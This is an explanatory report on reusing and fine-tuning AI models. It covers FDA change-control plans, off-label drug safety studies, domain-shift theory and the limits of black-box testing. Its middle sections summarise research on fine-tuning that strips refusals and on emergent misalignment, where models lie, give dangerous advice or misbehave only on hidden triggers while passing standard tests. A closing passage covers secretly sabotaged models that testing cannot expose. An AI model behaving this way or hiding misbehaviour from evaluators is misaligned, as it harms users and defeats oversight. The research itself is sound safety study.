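Makers of AI devices may want to retrain their models often, and a new submission for every significant update would be slow. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, though companies do not have to have one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI, recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

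FDA officials explained how a plan works in a January 2025 webinar on the previous version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Before an update, the company checks that the plan lists the modification, that the company has followed the agreed methods and that the new version meets the agreed performance targets. If all three are true, the company records the update in its own files and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and the company will usually need to make a new submission.

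In the officials' example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers using a drug that makes them easier to see. The plan allows retraining to make the software faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight to customers. To use the software with a different dose of the drug, the company has to return to the FDA, because the plan did not mention doses.

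Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has had an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used for retraining and show that it did no worse than the old version in specific patient groups.

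A plan cannot cover a new intended use. The FDA officials said that modifications must stay within the existing intended use and, in general, within the "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients. They allowed narrow exceptions to the second requirement, such as adding another compatible device. A plan can also cover retraining for a subgroup of the patients already included. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, the FDA's 2024 draft for all kinds of device also treated changes as generally unsuitable if they need new clinical data or extend a device to a new patient population. In RAPS's *FDA official discusses use cases*, the FDA's Jessica Paulsen said that some applicants "shoot for the moon" and try to modify the intended use. Under the August 2025 guidance, an authorised plan is still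 not blanket permission for new intended uses, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

A plan could still be useful in Move A. The officials said that plans should specify whether a modification applies everywhere or only locally. The company could therefore agree in advance to retrain the sorter on each new hospital's messages, and to release it there only if it caught a set share of the urgent ones. The sorter would then be tested for each hospital without a new application. But a company that sold the same unmodified sorter to every hospital would not need a plan, and could skip the local test.

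Few companies have used these plans so far. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) from 2023 to 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The samples evidently differ, but most devices had no plan in either. Dabek and colleagues suspect that unidentified barriers limit the plans' use. The plans also matter outside the US. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats them as the most developed model for the Act's exemption for changes declared in advance.

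### Drugs and off-label prescribing

Off-label prescribing means prescribing an approved drug for a condition the regulator has not approved it for. It is legal in the US and Canada and is sometimes the best option, for instance when a disease is too rare for anyone to have run the trials needed for approval.

The best-known study of the safety of off-label prescribing in adults is by Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*. They followed 46,021 patients of primary care clinics in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The study was possible because doctors had to enter the reason for every prescription, and for stopping any drug, in the clinics' electronic records. The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* adds that the typical follow-up was about a year, and that the study counted 3,484 adverse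 events, each a case in which a patient stopped taking a drug because of harm.

Boggs reports in *Adverse events more common with off-label drug use* that about 12% of the prescriptions studied were off-label, and that 81% of those lacked strong scientific evidence. The researchers compared rates of harm per 10,000 person-months (a person-month is one patient taking a drug for a month). They also calculated hazard ratios, which compare the risk of off-label use with that of on-label use after adjusting for differences between patients, such as how many drugs they took.

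| Use of the drug | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 (reference) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |

At these rates, out of every 1,000 people taking a drug for a year, about 15 would stop because of harm if the use was on-label, 16 if it was off-label with strong evidence, and 26 if it was off-label without strong evidence. Eguale told Boggs that off-label use with strong evidence carried "the same risk" as on-label use. That is slightly too strong, because the confidence interval includes a risk up to 38% higher. But the risk was clearly higher for off-label use without strong evidence.

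The difference may partly reflect which patients get off-label drugs. The dermatologist Steven Feldman told Boggs that many probably had no standard treatment available or had already tried one. He thought the extra risk was too small to justify regulation. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, the pharmacist Tobias Dreischulte suggests that these patients may be more vulnerable, which may be why drug companies left them out of trials.

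This objection has some force, but it does not explain why off-label patients did about as well as on-label patients when strong evidence supported the off-label use. Those patients may have been healthier or taken safer drugs. Doctors may also have been quicker to stop an off-label drug when a patient complained, and stopping it would count as an adverse event. The comparison also measures harms but not benefits, so a drug that did nothing would look perfectly safe.

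### Later studies

Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, examined about 1.6 million US prescriptions for 46,770 people from 2016 to 2021. The drug was off-label for all of the patient's recorded conditions in 25% of prescriptions, and for the condition linked to the prescription in around 44%. After adjusting for 477 medical conditions and other factors, they found that people with more on-label prescriptions were in better health. Someone whose prescriptions were all on-label was 3.4 percentage points less likely to report any limitation in daily life than someone whose were all off-label.

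This finding is consistent with the Quebec study, but it does not test whether evidence for a use matters, because Blankart and Lichtenberg did not separate well-supported off-label uses from the rest. They also describe their results as correlations. People who are hard to treat may end up with both worse health and more off-label drugs. The two studies also had different findings about who gets these drugs. Eguale and colleagues found that sicker patients were less likely to receive them, while Blankart and Lichtenberg found worse health among people who took more of them.

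Their data also show that an approved use can be wrong for a particular patient. By their count, 56% of on-label prescriptions and 49% of off-label ones were contraindicated, meaning that the patient had another condition that made the drug too risky.

A smaller study of 230 children at an Italian hospital found no overall link between off-label use and adverse reactions. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reported reactions after 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones. The odds of a reaction were about six times higher for children on two off-label drugs and 15 times higher for those on three, though the plausible range for the second estimate is 3 to 87. The children on two or three off-label drugs may also have been more seriously ill.

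China's 2021 Physician Law allows off-label prescribing in special circumstances if evidence supports the use and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* collects studies from 2021 to 2024, and in three of them the evidence was insufficient for 19%, 22% and 62% of off-label prescriptions. These figures suggest that many doctors prescribe without the required evidence, though they do not show whether the law improved prescribing.

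### From prescriptions to models

The Quebec comparison between off-label drugs with and without strong evidence is the most useful result for the reuse of models. A Canadian ban on off-label prescribing would have stopped about 3,400 prescriptions in the study that had strong evidence behind them and caused harm at nearly the same rate as on-label ones. It would also have stopped about 14,400 prescriptions that lacked strong evidence and caused harm more often. A rule requiring evidence for the new use could have separated the two groups, so the study gives some support to allowing reuse after re-evaluation rather than strictly binding models to their original purposes.

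Medicine also gives a reason to doubt that people will gather evidence for new uses unprompted. Doctors have years of training and, as *On-Label or Off-Label?* notes, may be legally liable if an off-label drug harms someone. Even so, four in five off-label prescriptions in Quebec lacked strong evidence. An office manager who puts an existing model to a new use may know much less about it than a doctor knows about a drug. The manager also may not have to record the new use, and without such records nobody could repeat the Quebec study for models.

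Doctors have other advantages. They need a licence to practise, prescribe to one patient at a time, and can stop the drug if the patient reacts badly. A model can process thousands of messages before anyone notices that it is missing the urgent ones.

Evidence about a drug also transfers more easily than evidence about a model. Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same substance, so doctors in different towns can rely on the same trials, with some allowance for differences between patients. Copies of a model can be identical too, but their inputs may differ, and hospital AI has sometimes done worse at new sites. Anyone with the weights can also alter the model cheaply. A second hospital therefore needs evidence that covers its own version of the model and the messages it receives.

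Off-label prescribing is supposed to help the person who takes the drug. Studies of it measure whether that person comes to harm, so they are relevant to Moves A and B. They offer almost no evidence about Move C, where the insurer benefits from the model and the applicants are harmed by it.

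## Experiments on what fine-tuning changes outside its target task

Unlike a drug prescribed off-label, a fine-tuned model differs from the version its developer tested. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and usually test those refusals before release. A hospital that fine-tunes a chat model to sort messages may unintentionally change how the model responds to someone who wants help with fraud.

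### Refusals after training on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets commonly used to make models more helpful. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade.

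| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model has different starting rates because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. The fine-tuned models still did ordinary tasks well, so a company that checked only whether its chatbot had improved would have seen nothing wrong. Refusals weakened more for some subjects, including malware and fraud, than for others.

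Both models are now old, but later work has found similar results. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several of these studies and reviews the explanations for them. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of an answer and to depend on a small share of the weights, so further training of any kind can disturb it. The damage may also depend on how similar the new data are to the developer's safety training data. None of these explanations requires the new data to be harmful.

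*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the result to three models that accept sound. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. That was a worst case, because the researchers specially selected the recordings, and a company using ordinary ones should not expect an increase that large.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

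In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in work that *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Each answer contained code with a security hole and no warning about it. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

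In most experiments on the effect, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether the answer is honest and harmless) and for coherence. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excludes gibberish.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions its team had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model behaves in general, though 6% would still be alarming in a product. The effect also varied between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that, among models other than GPT-4o, it was strongest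 in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other, which they called "educational", contained the same insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

The secure dataset did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code alone cannot explain it. Neither did the educational dataset, which had the same answers as the insecure one, so the insecure code alone cannot explain it either. The remaining difference is what the exchange implies about the assistant, which helps a teacher in the educational dataset and quietly harms someone who trusts it in the insecure one.

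Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational control can also produce misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same dataset and found significant misalignment when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose, as the training requests had. The wording of the training requests still matters, but it may help determine when the misbehaviour appears as well as whether it does.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on good and bad answers in four subjects, then asked it general questions.

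| Subject of the training data | Misaligned answers before training | After training on good answers | After training on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.08% | 1.34% | 4.01% |
| Law | 0.08% | 0.33% | 25.29% |
| Medicine | 0.08% | 0.00% | 19.75% |
| Security | 0.08% | 0.12% | 26.25% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. For code, about a third of the increase also appeared in the control model, which was trained on secure code, so the security holes do not explain all of it. In the other subjects, training on good answers did almost no damage.

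### Why a narrow task has broad effects

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One component was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

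They concluded that a model learns many characters, or personas, from the text in its original training. Fine-tuning it on bad advice can strengthen a persona who gives bad advice, along with that persona's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models. Strengthening just one component caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the components, and found many stories about villains and domination.

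Giordani instead suggests that the training erodes the model's earlier alignment. For a harmful answer about killing people, the model trained on insecure code assigned probabilities similar to those from the version not trained as an assistant, while the aligned version assigned much lower ones. If Giordani is right, emergent misalignment has much in common with the loss of refusals after harmless training.

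One of OpenAI's experiments is evidence against a simple version of the explanation that fine-tuning erodes safety training. The researchers repeated their training on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary model, even though it had no such safety training to lose. Giordani could reply that the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and that fine-tuning weakened this behavior. This is also compatible with the persona explanation, since a persona may take over more easily once the usual assistant behavior has weakened.

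### How common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. They then asked the models to finish neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models became more misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o showed the effect again.

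*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between a model's size and how much it changed. This doesn't really conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation, which comes mostly from models several times larger than the largest one tested here (70 billion parameters). The two newest models changed least. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed at all, possibly because the training method affected only part of the model, which has an unusual design.

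The subject of the training data makes a bigger difference. All 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became more misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. Training a model to endanger patients should make it do badly on questions about harm, but this overlap between the training data and the questions does not explain everything. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education made over 40% of its answers misaligned, compared with under 5% before. Its answers to questions about safety were the worst affected, but it also gave bad answers to everyday questions about relationships.

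All these datasets are artificial, and few organisations would knowingly train a model on thousands of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples to see how much bad data caused misalignment. It appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took 75%. With text written by people, they found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A hospital with a few careless labels among its messages is probably not close to these conditions.

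However, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless data about unusual aesthetic tastes and on toilet humour. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% respectively were misaligned, slightly more than Kaczér and colleagues found after fine-tuning on insecure code. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that harmless data can cause the effect. The results could also mean that rates this low are hard to interpret, especially as their paper shows that the rate changes considerably when a different judge scores the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise describes the effect as brittle and highly sensitive to minor features of the training data.

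A low rate can also be falsely reassuring. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. Averaged over their eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but the models discriminated more than before.

They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

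Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Discrimination shifted by 0.18. For a model that discriminated in 20% of its answers before training, this would be an increase of about 14 percentage points (0.18 × 80), to 34%. Training on wrong mathematics also produced a score of zero on the usual questions, but it shifted deception by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. But a hospital that tested its sorter with only the eight usual questions could miss a change that matters to patients.

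### Preventing and reversing the damage

Stopping training earlier sometimes prevents misalignment outside the target task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned elsewhere. Five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment had an earlier copy that was still aligned and had learned at least 90% of the task. OpenAI does not give customers such copies of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers made each training step much smaller. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the performance on the task. When the training data was reckless medical advice, no model could learn 90% of the task and stay aligned.

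A developer can also change the training itself. Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways of doing this. The best overall method mixed 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, using examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This cut misalignment by 94% on average, and the model still learned its intended task.

Other methods interfered more with what the model was meant to learn. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour stopped it from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, which requires a change in behaviour. Another method pushes the model towards an "evil" persona during training, so that training does not need to shift the weights in that direction. It cut misalignment by 97%, but it did harm in a separate experiment in which a model learned mathematics by trial and reward. Accuracy there normally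 rose from 66% to 91%, but with the stronger version of this method it fell to 38%.

Mixing examples of refusing into the training data only partly reverses the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues added up to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data and retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of answers with the worst grade fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

Further training can reduce misalignment, but the repair may be less complete than it appears. After fine-tuning on insecure code had misaligned GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples also seemed to realign models almost at once, but the researchers found that much of the effect came from differences in answer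 length. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports only partial recovery in a model that interprets images. After repair, the model no longer invented a skydiving scene for an unrelated picture, but it described the picture using judgmental stereotypes.

More seriously, a repair can hide the misbehaviour from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but 8.7% were misaligned when the researchers asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

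The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions. When the instructions asked for the answer in a programming format, the rate was 22.3% even with only 20% insecure code in the mix. A misaligned model that was then trained on up to 10,000 good conversations passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained hints of code.

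Dubiński and colleagues got similar results with "inoculation", which adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model does not adopt it by default. That instruction could later trigger the misbehaviour, and so could innocent instructions with similar wording. All three remedies still reduced misalignment, so developers have reason to use them, but they can't rely on general questions alone to show that the misalignment is gone.

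This is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes a model for a product, because general tests rarely include inputs that resemble the training data, and those are the inputs the product will mostly receive. A hospital should test its sorter on messages like those it was trained on, as well as on the questions researchers normally use.

### Fine-tuned models from a public hub

Most of these researchers trained their own models, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that others had already fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They began with about 2,700 models derived from four popular small ones. A keyword filter left about 1,300, and they then used a language model to check how well each model's documentation described its task, training method, data and safety. They read the best-documented entries and picked a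 varied set by hand.

The main comparison covers eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four related to Qwen3-1.7B. It uses 15 public benchmarks to score each model from 0 to 100 on four measures. The table gives the average difference from the original chat model, where negative numbers are worse.

| Measure | Llama group | Qwen group |
|---|---|---|
| Not complying with harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
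| Not assisting cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests instead of refusing | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

So safety fell somewhat in one family and not at all, on average, in the other. The most consistent loss was in general ability. Safety also varied widely among the Qwen models, even though their average was stable. A coding model lost 13 points on harmful requests, while a model for operating other software gained 18. The second model had also become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of its safety gain came from refusing more requests in general, which made it less useful.

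The Llama average should exclude one of its eight models, the version from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, because that model's low safety score does not come from fine-tuning the chat model. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1. Both groups also include models that someone made unsafe on purpose, but excluding those changes the averages little.

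These figures are not an estimate for fine-tuned models in general. Han and Takahashi chose models for variety rather than at random, and they say that their selection favours well-documented models, whose developers may also train more carefully. The models in the table are tiny by current standards, and a dozen of them cannot represent the thousands on the site. The study does establish that a buyer cannot assume a published model is as safe as its parent, or work out the difference from its description. Safety notes in the documentation were a poor guide to the scores.

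Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the internal activity pattern associated with refusing. The shift was only weakly related to the overall loss in scores, so this easier check could not replace the benchmarks.

Han and Takahashi also tried a repair that requires no further training: a small, removable change to the weights, calculated once from the original chat model. In the Llama group, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. In the Qwen group, safety improvements came with larger increases in needless refusals and larger losses of general ability than in the Llama group. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the repair would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

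### Fine-tuning as a reason to test again

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that a safety evaluation of the original model does not automatically cover a fine-tuned version, but not that most fine-tuned models are dangerous. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in several experiments, but the public models varied widely and some became safer. Emergent misalignment is more dramatic, but it mostly results from training on data that a careful organisation would not use.

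This is a reason for re-evaluation that does not depend on purpose. If the hospital retrains its sorter every year on new messages, the weights change while the purpose stays the same, so a rule that binds the sorter to its purpose would not require new tests. The AI Act's compute threshold would not cover the change either. The company that made the original model cannot do the tests in advance because it has not seen the hospital's data.

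The amount of testing should depend on what the model can do. A sorter that can only output "urgent" or "not urgent" can do little to help with fraud, so the hospital can reasonably focus on urgent messages it misses. In Move B, the same model writes to patients without a nurse reading its replies, so patients would directly receive any reckless advice or any harmful answer it should have refused to give. Before that move, the hospital should compare the fine-tuned model with the original on harmful requests, harmless requests it might wrongly refuse, and realistic patient messages. If it finds a problem and retrains the model, it has to repeat the comparison.

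These tests would do little about Move C, where the main worry is that the scores are accurate. In Move A, the second hospital receives an exact copy of the sorter. If the first hospital tested the original properly after fine-tuning, copying it adds no new risk from fine-tuning, and any reason to test again has to come from the new setting.

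## Theory and tests of whether safety results carry over to a new setting

The first hospital's test results for its sorter still hold for that hospital's messages after another hospital copies the model (Move A). How useful they are to the second hospital depends on how its messages differ from the first hospital's.

### Three kinds of shift

The inputs can change. The second hospital may have older patients, or patients who write in Spanish or dictate their messages, so the sorter receives kinds of messages that were rare in its training data. Nurses at both hospitals would still give any particular message the same mark. The standard name for this kind of change is covariate shift (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 2*, university teaching slides).

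The outcome can be more or less common in a new setting. If a hospital runs a good emergency phone line, its sickest patients call instead of writing, so fewer of the messages in its inbox are urgent, but the urgent ones look much the same as anywhere else. This is usually called label shift.

The right answer for the same message can also change. A message about a weeping wound may be routine at a skin clinic but urgent at a transplant unit, whose patients take drugs that suppress the immune system. Tian calls this posterior drift. Move C is an extreme case, because an insurer that wants to predict costs needs different answers from the same text. A severe allergic reaction is urgent but fairly cheap to treat, while early kidney disease is rarely urgent but may cost an insurer for decades.

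These shifts often occur together, and some are easier to notice than others. The second hospital could spot unfamiliar inputs by comparing its messages with the first hospital's, without marking any. To find out whether the right answer has changed, its own nurses have to mark some messages and see where they disagree with the sorter.

### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting will work in another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user, who receives different mail but mostly agrees with the others about what spam is. They proved that

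εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + d₁(Dₛ, Dₜ) + min{Eₛ|fₛ(x) − fₜ(x)|, Eₜ|fₛ(x) − fₜ(x)|}

The left side, εₜ(h), is the share of inputs that the classifier h gets wrong in the new setting (t stands for target). It cannot exceed the sum of the terms on the right:

- εₛ(h) is the share it gets wrong in the old setting (s stands for source), which the original test estimates.
- d₁(Dₛ, Dₜ) is the distance between the two collections of inputs. To find it, take the group of inputs whose share differs most between the settings, and double the difference.
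- The last term is how much the right answers, fₛ and fₜ, differ for the same input x, averaged over whichever setting's inputs give the smaller figure.

Suppose the sorter gets 5% of messages wrong at the first hospital. Patients over 75 write 30% of the messages there and 50% at the second hospital, and the messages differ in no other way. The distance is then 2 × 20%, or 40%. If the two hospitals' nurses would disagree about 3% of messages, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 48% (5 + 40 + 3) at the second hospital. The actual rate may be close to 5%, because the sorter might handle older patients' messages well. The guarantee is weak because it must also hold for a sorter that fails on exactly the patients who are more common there.

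In general, nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from a sample. Ben-David and colleagues therefore proved a more practical version:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d(Dₛ, Dₜ) + λ

The full version adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. Here d covers only differences that could matter to classifiers of the same type. It is twice the largest change between the two settings in how often any two such classifiers disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error across both settings that a single classifier of that type can achieve. If the same weeping wound is urgent at one hospital and routine at the other, no classifier that sees only the text can be right at both, so λ is larger.

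The second hospital can estimate the distance from unmarked messages. Roughly, it trains another program to tell which hospital a message came from. The distance is zero if the program can only guess and 2 if it is always right. At 2, half the distance is already an error rate of 100%, so the guarantee is worthless. But a large distance is only a reason to test the sorter, not evidence that it fails, because the program might be recognising the hospital's name in the greeting. A small distance is not enough to show that the sorter works, because λ could still be large, and the hospital cannot estimate λ without marks from its own nurses.

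The theorem covers classifiers that choose between two answers. It does not apply to the written replies in Move B, where "wrong" has no single definition.

### The same error rate with fewer correct flags

As in the earlier comparison of two hospitals, label shift alone can make a sorter's flags less reliable, and the effect can be much larger than it was there. Suppose the sorter has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it is right about 90% of urgent messages and 90% of the others. It then gets 10% of messages wrong whatever the mix. But if p is the share of messages that are urgent, the share of flags that are right is

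0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The table works this out for 1,000 messages at two hospitals.

| | 20% of messages urgent | 1% of messages urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Other messages flagged | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
| Flags that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Unflagged messages that are urgent | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |

At the hospital with few urgent messages, eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms, and nurses may start to ignore them. But an unflagged message is much less likely to be urgent there. The false alarms matter little if nurses use flags only to decide what to read first, but if a doctor has to make a phone call for each flag, the hospital will probably switch the sorter off.

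A bound on the overall error rate cannot reveal this problem. A hospital that receives the sorter needs to know the sorter's sensitivity and specificity separately, and to estimate what share of its own messages are urgent. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, which may not hold if the inputs have changed too.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the second hospital tests the sorter on 300 of its own messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 4.9%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that, in general, testers need about ln(1/η)/ε random tests for a 1 − η chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate ε. For 95% confidence this is about 3/ε, so ruling out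 a failure rate of 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 tests.

The 300 messages have to be a random sample of those the sorter will receive, and they have to include enough urgent ones. If 1% of the hospital's messages are urgent, the sample will contain about three. Even if the sorter makes no errors on the sample, that gives almost no evidence about how often it misses heart attacks. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages, nurses would need 300 urgent ones, and would have to read about 30,000 messages to find them.

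A clean result at one hospital may also mean little at another. Suppose one in a thousand messages at the first hospital is in Spanish, and the sorter gets every Spanish message wrong. If the 300 tests were run there, the chance of including no Spanish message would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, so the sorter would probably pass. At a hospital where 30% of messages are in Spanish, it would get at least 30% of all messages wrong.

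### The limits of black-box evaluation

Srivastava turns this problem into a theorem about black-box evaluation, in which testers see a model's outputs but not its internal workings. The testers draw m inputs at random from a test collection and estimate how risky the model will be in use. The model is either safe, or unsafe only on certain trigger inputs. For at least one of these two models, the testers' estimate will be wrong on average by at least

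(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Here ε is the share of test inputs that are triggers, δ is their share in actual use, and L is how much worse the outcome is on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Spanish example, ε is 0.001, δ is 0.3, L is 1 and m is 300. The average error is then at least 5.6 percentage points, however the testers analyse their results.

The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the testers have no inputs from the new setting and that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one except on triggers, where it behaves completely differently. Srivastava constructed these models as a worst case and does not suggest that ordinary trained models behave this way. A real sorter that fails on Spanish would probably also do badly on messages that mix Spanish and English, which would give the testers a clue.

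Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. The guaranteed error is much smaller for them, under 0.02 percentage points with the same ε and m, because the proof places the triggers at random, which makes them as rare in use as in testing. A large gap requires someone to produce triggers deliberately with a secret key. No feasible amount of black-box testing can then tell the models apart, under standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions. This should be a bigger worry for someone who downloads a model that a stranger could have sabotaged than for a hospital that trained its own.

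The second hospital can still re-evaluate the sorter because it has its own messages, which the testers in the theorem lack. The result counts against relying on the first hospital's test. It also gives the second hospital a reason to keep checking the sorter after it starts using it, in case its patients change.

Large developers already combine methods in this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Reading a model's outputs may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor models' internal activity. A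 hospital can do that only if it has the model's weights and people who know how to examine them.

### Questions outside a model's field

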